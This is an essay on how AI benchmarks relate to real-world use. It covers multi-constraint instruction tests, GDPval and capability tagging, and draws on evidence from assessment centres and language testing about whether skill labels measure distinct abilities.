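Real requests often contain several requirements, which supports using test prompts that do too. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) introduces RealInstruct, a set of instructions that people gave to chatbots, each split into a task and its constraints, which are requirements such as a length limit. The 302 instructions in the test set have an average of 3.5 constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that in IFEval, a well-known test of instruction following, 56.4 percent of items have one constraint, 33.1 percent have two and 10.5 percent have three, which works out to an average of about 1.5.

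The difference matters because extra constraints make a request harder. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, attributes its difficulty to the number of constraints rather than the length of the conversation.

*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,000 real instructions, with their constraints sorted into eight classes. It includes only instructions with several constraints, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all requests have more than one. Counting constraints also doesn't measure how many skills a request needs. A request for three short paragraphs with a title has several constraints but tests little besides formatting. Answering "is this contract fair?" takes careful reading, legal knowledge and judgement, even though the question sets no constraints.

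Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, counted skills more directly, but in benchmark tasks, not real requests. They had GPT-5 match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to work activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Of these tasks, 27.0 percent needed one skill and 32.6 percent needed four or more. They warn that a task can fit the right occupation but omit much of the context and procedure of the real work.

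### Capability tags from real questions

Capability labels can also come from real requests. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) object that automatic benchmarks are mostly designed to reproduce a ranking of models, which doesn't show developers what to fix. They had GPT-4o tag a large set of users' questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and arranged the tags in a tree. One branch runs from coding to programming languages to individual languages such as Python.

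Some tags had too few questions, so the researchers used a language model to write more. For each new question, the model took the tags of one real question and details from three others, then wrote a question that fit the tags. They didn't combine tags at random, because some combinations never occur in practice. ByteDance's writers followed a similar rule.

Five annotators compared generated questions with real ones and judged which was more likely to occur in the real world. They chose the generated question 27 percent of the time and the real one 21 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. This is good evidence that the generated questions resemble real ones, but it is not evidence about whether they predict performance in real use.

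The finished set has 3,343 questions and 2,082 tags, with at least 19 questions for each tag. It revealed several strengths and weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models that an overall ranking would not show. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest overall score of the 21 models tested but came seventh in role-play. GPT-OSS-20B ranked below Qwen3-8B overall but came second in coding. Among engineering subjects, GPT-OSS-120B came first in computer science and eleventh in bioengineering.

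A developer should be careful with the bioengineering result. Software found it by searching the tree for the places where the model's results varied most. With about 2,000 tags, and only 19 questions for some of them, a few large differences will arise by chance. The minimum of 19 also implies that questions have almost 12 tags each on average, though some tags may be broader versions of others. Each answer gets one score, so poor writing could lower the result for bioengineering. Even if the weakness is real, the tag names only a subject, so the developer still doesn't know whether the model lacks facts about bioengineering or reasons badly with them.

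### Whole work products

OpenAI's *GDPval* is near the realistic extreme of benchmark design. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A model might have to produce a legal brief, a slide deck or an engineering design, often from reference files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. The designers sorted tasks by occupation and did not try to isolate skills. Most tasks involve several of the skills listed in O\*NET.

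For the 220 tasks OpenAI has released, experts in the same occupation rank a model's work against a human professional's, without being told which is which, and explain their choice. In the 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Scores have since risen a great deal. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) lists published GDPval scores of 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 46.7 percent for Nemotron, although the same graders may not have produced both scores.

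Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3 percent catastrophic. In another 23 percent, the expert disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. In the remaining half or so, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A user who needs only an acceptable draft would therefore succeed more often than the win rate suggests.

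The graders' explanations also show why each model lost comparisons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't provide it, or ignored the reference data.

But "didn't follow instructions" describes the output without explaining what caused it. The model may have misread the request, lost track of it during a long task, or failed to open a file. The analysis also gave each loss at most one reason, so a report with a wrong total and an ugly layout counted under only one heading. A loss with an unclear explanation got no label.

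In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting. It then looked at its own work in 97 percent of attempts, up from 15 percent. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the formatting errors, but not all, therefore came from not checking, which a developer can fix without making the model better at designing slides.

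In another experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length by removing details such as where to find data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Like removing the customer from τ²-Bench, this experiment changes one demand of a realistic task and measures the effect. The result also suggests that the standard version is easier than much real work, in which nobody writes down everything a worker needs to know.

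### The price of realism

Realistic tasks take experts a long time to grade. For its main results, OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks and each model, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model required roughly 2,000 hours. OpenAI also offers an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agrees with a human expert 66 percent of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71 percent of the time. The grader agrees with people less often when it grades OpenAI's more capable models.

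The expense keeps the number of tasks small. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation and the released set has five. If a model's true win rate is 50 percent and each task yields one result, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 points with 30 tasks and 44 points with five. Repeated comparisons reduce the noise from graders but don't measure how the model would do on other tasks in the same job.

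Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate with only low to medium confidence that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. They spent less than $1,000 to generate 50 prompts for each of 43 of the same occupations by having GPT-5-mini play a worker. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks, which often require files, tools and a finished product, are better than their own text prompts for a chatbot.

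Using logged requests saves the work of writing tasks, but the logs reflect the people who already use chatbots. Wan and colleagues searched 4.5 million public conversations and found at least 50 suitable requests for only 143 of 2,087 work activities. They estimate that an exhaustive search would cover no more than 38.6 percent. The mix of requests can also affect how models compare. gpt-oss-120b tied for first place on a random sample of the public requests but led clearly on the 143 sets of work requests.

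Designers who choose scenarios themselves introduce their own biases. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that management accounts for 1.4 percent of the examples in the agent benchmarks they studied, although they classify 88 percent of management work as digital. Most of the examples are in computing and mathematics, which provide 7.6 percent of US jobs. GDPval covers more kinds of work, but its designers chose mainly digital occupations with large total wages. They left out tasks that depend on private data, specialised company software or conversation with colleagues. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle, for example, a care worker's paperwork.

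### Predicting one benchmark from others

If realistic tests capture something that simpler tests miss, their scores should contain some distinct information. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for it in the scores that the firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 6, 2026. The study covers twelve benchmarks, four of which Zhu calls economic because they imitate paid work or tasks with several steps and tools:

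- GDPval, scored here by comparing models' work in pairs.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands to a computer.
- τ³-Banking, in which an agent handles banking requests under a bank's rules.
- τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark.

The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding and physics, long documents, and instruction following. Ninety-six model configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort.

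**The structural test** checks whether the economic benchmarks share a pattern of their own. Zhu used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying quantities, or factors. Zhu kept only the factors that accounted for more variation than random data would produce. If each benchmark contributes one unit of variation, the first factor accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The second accounts for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only one factor passes. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so Zhu also removed the trend with release date, and again only one factor passed. By this test, the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability.

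When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks were most closely tied to the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, was more closely tied to it than τ²-Bench or τ³-Banking was, so "economic ability" would be a doubtful name for that factor.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Each prediction was fitted on some of the models and checked on the rest. The table shows how much of the variation in the hidden scores each method explained, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

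| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| The average of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 81% |

Compared with the simple average, the three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. By this test, the other benchmarks contain useful information about economic scores that a single average loses.

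The two tests give different results partly because they have different thresholds. The structural test requires a second pattern strong enough to stand out from noise, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. In the predictive test, a weak pattern counts if it consistently improves the predictions. The tests also check for different things. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks as well, by an average of 0.048. So the whole set seems to measure more than one thing, but the economic benchmarks are not necessarily the ones that differ.

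The gain also depends on the statistical method. It appears with two linear methods, but with two that use decision trees, the three factors predict worse than the average. Zhu gives the linear results more weight because those methods predicted more accurately overall.

The predictive test forecasts one benchmark from others, and Magic-Bench-377's correlation of about 0.8 with a public leaderboard compares two sets of ratings, so neither measures success in real use. The predictive test's eleven predictors also include the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test, but that an outside measure of professional work would still be necessary.

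Wan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a matching scenario helps. Their inexpensive occupation prompts ranked ten models much as GDPval did for the same occupations, with an average correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons, the prompts predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though not every result was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation has a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over occupations reduces this uncertainty only partly, because the same models appear in each. GDPval is also a benchmark, so these results don't directly show how well the prompts predict real use.

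### From a win rate to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what a GDPval score might mean at work. Suppose that a professional asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task alone if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional needs without help. For GPT-5, M is about 4 minutes, R is 109, w is 0.39 and H is 404. The total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 percent, would make the professional slower. With these review times, a model must win about 28 percent of comparisons to save any time.

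The same win rate could therefore bring a large saving in a job where checking is quick and a loss in one where it is slow. The formula probably underestimates the benefit in one respect, because it assumes the professional discards every losing draft, but experts considered about half of GPT-5's acceptable. But it also omits the harm from serious mistakes that the professional misses during review. These are calculations from benchmark results, and only observing people at work could confirm them.

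### The case for simple tests as predictors

Single-skill tests have a statistical advantage because their scores contain less random error, which weakens any prediction. Suppose a realistic test would correlate with success in use at 0.9 if it had unlimited tasks and perfect graders, but half of the variance in its scores is noise. The correlation falls to 0.9 × √0.5, or 0.64. A large set of single-skill tests might reach only 0.75 under the same ideal conditions, but if 5 percent of its variance is noise, its correlation falls only to 0.75 × √0.95, or 0.73. The single-skill tests would then predict better, and they would cost much less.

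Zhu's results give this argument some support, since a plain average of other benchmarks explains 77 percent of the variation in economic scores. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings, which break questions down by ability, also helped predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. A company that wants a rough ranking of many models may not need more realistic tests.

But the benchmarks in Zhu's average are not single-skill tests. They include graduate-level science questions, research coding and the other economic benchmarks. The average also predicts better because the models differ widely, and many of those differences come from age and size. A buyer usually chooses among a few good models released at about the same time. If those models' scores have half the standard deviation of the full group, and the prediction errors stay the same size, the average explains only 1 − 0.23/0.25, or 8 percent,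 of the differences between them.

Single-skill scores can also rank models in the wrong order, and so lead a buyer to choose the wrong one, if some models' scores drop more than others' when they combine skills. On AgentCoMa, one commercial model did better than another on both separate parts but much worse on the combined questions.

To compare the two kinds of test, an employer could assign several models to workers at random and measure how much acceptable work the workers finish. Researchers would then spend the same amount on a realistic test and on a set of single-skill tests, and see which better predicted the results. Equal spending matters because the money for 2,000 hours of expert grading could instead pay for a very large number of prompts that test counting.

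## Evidence from tests of people

Employers have decades of evidence on how well realistic tests of job candidates predict performance at work. Many use *assessment centres*, in which candidates complete a series of simulated work tasks, such as a role play, a group discussion and a presentation. Trained assessors watch each exercise and rate the candidate on dimensions such as leadership and communication. The exercises correspond to a benchmark's realistic prompts, and the dimensions to its capability labels. Employers use the overall rating to decide whom to hire or promote, and the dimension scores to decide what training someone needs.

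### Ratings that follow the exercise

If ratings measure the skills they are named after, a candidate's communication rating in the role play should be similar to their communication rating in the presentation. In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher used factor analysis to test this in three assessment centres. They found that ratings clustered by exercise rather than by skill. Critics objected that the three centres were unusual and the analysis unsuitable, but a follow-up paper, *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings*, found the same pattern in five more datasets.

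The course notes *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* report average correlations from a 2003 meta-analysis by David Woehr and Winfred Arthur. When assessors rated people after each exercise, ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated at only 0.29, while ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise correlated at 0.58.

Later researchers split the variation in ratings into separate sources. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) compares four such studies. The table shows what accounts for differences in candidates' dimension scores, averaged over exercises.

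| Source of variation | New Zealand retailer, 2005 | US government, 2013 | South-East Asia, 2016 | UK police, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well in general | 32% | 34% | 53% | 36% |
| Doing better in some exercises than others | 34% | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Doing better on a dimension in every exercise | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Doing better on a dimension in one exercise only | not estimated | 15% | 9% | 2% |
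| Error | 32% | 26% | 11% | 25% |

Diagnosis depends on the third row. At the New Zealand retailer, assessors rated every dimension in every exercise, so general ability and success in particular exercises affected all of a candidate's dimension scores equally. Any difference between a candidate's leadership and communication scores therefore came from the 2 percent of variation due to dimensions and the 32 percent due to error. If the errors on different dimensions were independent, only about 6 percent (2/34) of the variation in such differences was real. The scores would have given little basis for advising a candidate to work on communication rather than leadership.

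### The dispute over the calculation

Other methods attribute a larger share of the variation to dimensions, such as 22 percent in one meta-analysis from 2006. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (2011) merged narrow dimensions into broad ones, which accounted for 13 percent of the variation, and exercises for 41 percent. Both used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher proposes a set of factors and tests how well they reproduce the correlations. Dewberry objects that older models, like the one from 2006, often failed to reach a usable solution. Newer models with a few broad dimensions have largely overcome that problem, but Dewberry argues that the method still can't separate a stable strength in communication from one that appears in a single exercise.

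Researchers also disagree about what the fourth row of the table means. *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects* (Putka and Hoffman, 2013), the source of the US figures, suggests that some situations bring out a trait more than others. For example, an extravert may talk a lot at a party but not at a funeral. Dewberry thinks the 15 percent may instead be because many centres rate different dimensions in different exercises. But the UK police centres did that too, and their figure was only 2 percent.

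The answer affects how reliable the scores appear. Reliability is the share of variation that counts as signal rather than error, and a common minimum is 0.80. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues calculated it two ways for 2,917 police candidates in *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (2022). When they counted differences between exercises as error, because a dimension score is supposed to hold across situations, reliability averaged 0.38. Almost all of that came from general performance. When they scored by exercise and counted those differences as signal, reliability averaged 0.91.

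Dewberry considers the case against dimension scores proved "beyond reasonable doubt". The newest meta-analysis, *What do assessment center ratings reflect?* (Ingold, Heimann and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 samples with 4,963 candidates. General performance and performance in particular exercises were again the largest sources of reliable variation. But the size of every source, including dimensions, differed substantially between centres, so a result from one centre may not hold in another.

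Researchers can also check the labels against ratings from outside the assessment centre. In *Do overall dimension ratings from assessment centres show external construct-related validity?*, Wirz, Melchers and colleagues (2020) did this in three samples, using ratings of the same dimensions by supervisors, customers or the candidates themselves. The ratings grouped by who gave them, and the researchers found no factors corresponding to the dimensions.

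The exercise pattern could come from a halo effect, as with judge models, or from candidates who really do better in some situations. The evidence mostly favours the second explanation. In the US centres, a single assessor's ratings had a reliability of 0.76, so assessors largely agreed. In the South-East Asian centres, differences between assessors explained at most 11 percent of the variation. But these figures can't rule out a halo that all the assessors share, such as a good first impression that makes a candidate seem better at everything.

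### Useful predictions from doubtful labels

Overall ratings still predict job performance. A 1987 meta-analysis by Barbara Gaugler and colleagues, also outlined in *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the two, or about 0.36 after corrections for problems such as unreliable supervisor ratings and missing job data for rejected candidates. If both measures follow a bell curve, a candidate in the top half of the ratings has a 62 percent chance of being in the top half at work when the correlation is 0.36, and a 57 percent chance when it is 0.21.

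Dimension scores also predict performance. Wirz and colleagues cite studies in which adding these scores to tests of mental ability and personality improved predictions. Defenders of dimensions take this as evidence that the labels are meaningful. Dewberry replies that each dimension score is an average over exercises, so it also reflects general performance and success in the exercises, which could explain the prediction. An employer can therefore use an assessment centre to choose managers even if its separate scores for leadership and communication are almost meaningless.

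### Attempts to make the labels work

Researchers have tried several ways to get assessors to separate the dimensions. The table gives averages from Woehr and Arthur's meta-analysis. If a remedy works, the first correlation should rise and the second should fall.

| How the centre worked | Same dimension, different exercises | Different dimensions, same exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after each exercise | 0.29 | 0.58 |
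| Ratings of each dimension across all exercises | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Untrained assessors | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Trained assessors | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Less than a day of training | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| One to five days of training | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Managers as assessors | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Psychologists as assessors | 0.45 | 0.40 |

**Scoring one dimension across all exercises** raised the first correlation by 0.14 and lowered the second by 0.10. Part of the rise may come from the assessors, since someone who rates a candidate's communication in three exercises at one sitting may give more similar ratings than the behaviour warranted. The averages also come from different centres, which may have differed in other ways.

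**Training** makes assessors' ratings more accurate, but its effect on how they rate separate dimensions is less clear. In frame-of-reference training, assessors learn a shared standard by rating practice examples and discussing the correct scores. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, found that this training improves accuracy. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) combined four experiments in which 471 students either received this training or watched a general video about assessment, then rated one strong and one weak manager on film. The difference between the two managers accounted for 54.6 percent of the variation in trained students' ratings and 33.5 percent in the other students' ratings. Differences between dimensions accounted for only 3.0 and 2.3 percent, respectively.

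These two films were a poor test of whether training helps assessors tell dimensions apart. Experienced raters had given the weak manager 2.7 on four of the five dimensions and 3.5 on the fifth, so there was little difference for assessors to detect.

**Using fewer dimensions** had mixed results. In *Number of Assessment Center Dimensions as a Determinant of Assessor Accuracy* (Gaugler and Thornton, 1989), 131 students rated performances on three, six or nine dimensions. According to Jackson and colleagues, students with fewer dimensions sorted behaviour into the right categories more often and rated it more accurately, but they were no better at keeping the dimensions distinct. The UK police grouped 11 dimensions into four broad categories to make the assessors' task easier, but dimensions still explained only 1 percent of the variation.

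The largest difference in the table is between managers and psychologists. The first correlation is higher than the second only for psychologists. An experiment by Lievens, in *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, suggests that the candidates matter too. Psychologists, managers and students rated performances that varied in how consistent they were across exercises and how much they differed between dimensions. Lievens found good evidence for the dimensions only in the psychologists' ratings, and only for one type of candidate. Expert judges may therefore be necessary, but they can't find separate strengths in a candidate who doesn't show any. All four studies in Dewberry's comparison used managers or supervisors as assessors, so they are weaker evidence about centres that use psychologists.

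### From grammar items to whole messages

Language testers faced a similar choice. Many tests in the 1950s used *discrete-point* items, each of which tested one feature of the language, such as whether to write "she go" or "she goes". In 1961, experts met in Washington to plan a new English test for foreign students at American universities. The psychologist John Carroll gave the opening address, as the language-testing scholar Anthony Green recounts.

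Carroll argued that testers should add *integrative* tasks, which depend more on whether the whole message gets across than on any particular rule. A student may know many rules separately and still be unable to follow a lecture at normal speed. Integrative tasks also sample more of the language at once, and testers don't have to predict which grammar points will trouble speakers of each first language. Carroll still wanted to keep some discrete-point items.

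In the 1970s, the linguist John Oller made the stronger claim that one general language ability lay behind scores on different kinds of language test. Two popular integrative tests were dictation and the cloze test, in which students fill in words missing from a passage. Scores on these correlated highly with each other and with scores for grammar, vocabulary and reading, and a single factor explained most of the variation. If he was right, a teacher would learn almost nothing from separate scores for reading and listening.

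Language researchers gave up this claim largely because Oller's method tends to produce one large factor even when the tests measure several abilities. Suppose a battery has two reading tests and two listening tests. Tests of the same skill correlate at 0.8, and tests of different skills at 0.6. The first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation, then explains (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4, or 75 percent. The second explains 15 percent, and a common rule would discard it because it explains less than one test's share of the total, which is 25 percent. But the battery measures two distinct abilities, which correlate at 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

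In the early 1980s, Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer found that a model with a single ability fitted their data worse than one that combined a general ability with more specific ones. Oller conceded in 1983 that the strongest form of the single-ability claim was wrong. Similarly, the single large factor that Zhu found in the scores of AI models may not mean that the models have only one underlying ability.

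### Starting from the task or from the ability

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, draws a more general distinction between assessing a performance for its own sake and using it to measure a skill. A company that needs slide decks can judge the decks themselves. If it uses them to measure reasoning, it also has to check that poor design skills aren't lowering the scores.

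A designer can start by choosing work that matters and then decide how to score it, as OpenAI did with GDPval. Another way is to start with an ability, then ask what behaviour would show it and which tasks would bring out that behaviour. Messick preferred to start with the ability where possible, because this makes it clearer what the scores mean beyond the task itself.

Messick was also sceptical of arguments that realistic tests are better simply because they avoid testing skills separately. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, issued in 1992 and published in a journal in 1994, he argues that component skills and abstract problems have a legitimate place in teaching. Calling a test "authentic" implies that it leaves out nothing important, and calling it "direct" implies that nothing irrelevant affects the score, so both labels need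 evidence.

### How AI models differ from job candidates

A benchmark designer can borrow the check that Sackett and Dreher used. If the scores measure the skills they are named after, models' counting scores on one set of prompts should correlate more strongly with their counting scores on another set than with their placement scores on the same prompts. ByteDance reported low correlations between dimensions, but the check also needs the correlation for the same skill across sets of prompts. Assessment centres are a closer comparison for broad ratings from 1 to 5 than for test points, because counting cats takes much less judgement than rating leadership.

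AI models are also much easier than people to test repeatedly. A candidate who has done a role play once will remember it, so an assessor can't easily repeat it to tell a lasting weakness from a bad day. A developer can run the same prompt 50 times, then remove one requirement and run it 50 more times, a comparison no assessment centre can make with the same person under the same conditions.

Benchmarks can also include far more items than the New Zealand centre's three exercises. If a candidate could do 300 exercises, and the effects of exercises and error averaged out, error would shrink from 32 units to 0.32 while the dimension's 2 units stayed the same. About 86 percent of the variation in differences between dimension scores would then be real, instead of 6 percent. This assumes that the 2 units are a real effect, which is uncertain for such a small estimate. It also requires 300 different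 exercises, not repeats of one.

Skills may also be related differently in AI models than in people. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and general performance explains a third to a half of the variation in the four assessment-centre studies. Scores also correlate strongly across AI models, but a change in training can improve one of a model's skills while damaging another. A good overall result is therefore a less dependable guide to a model's untested skills than to a person's. For example, an employer can safely assume that a designer who follows complicated instructions can also draw the right number of objects, but GPT-4o often miscounted in ByteDance's evaluation even though it followed prompts best.
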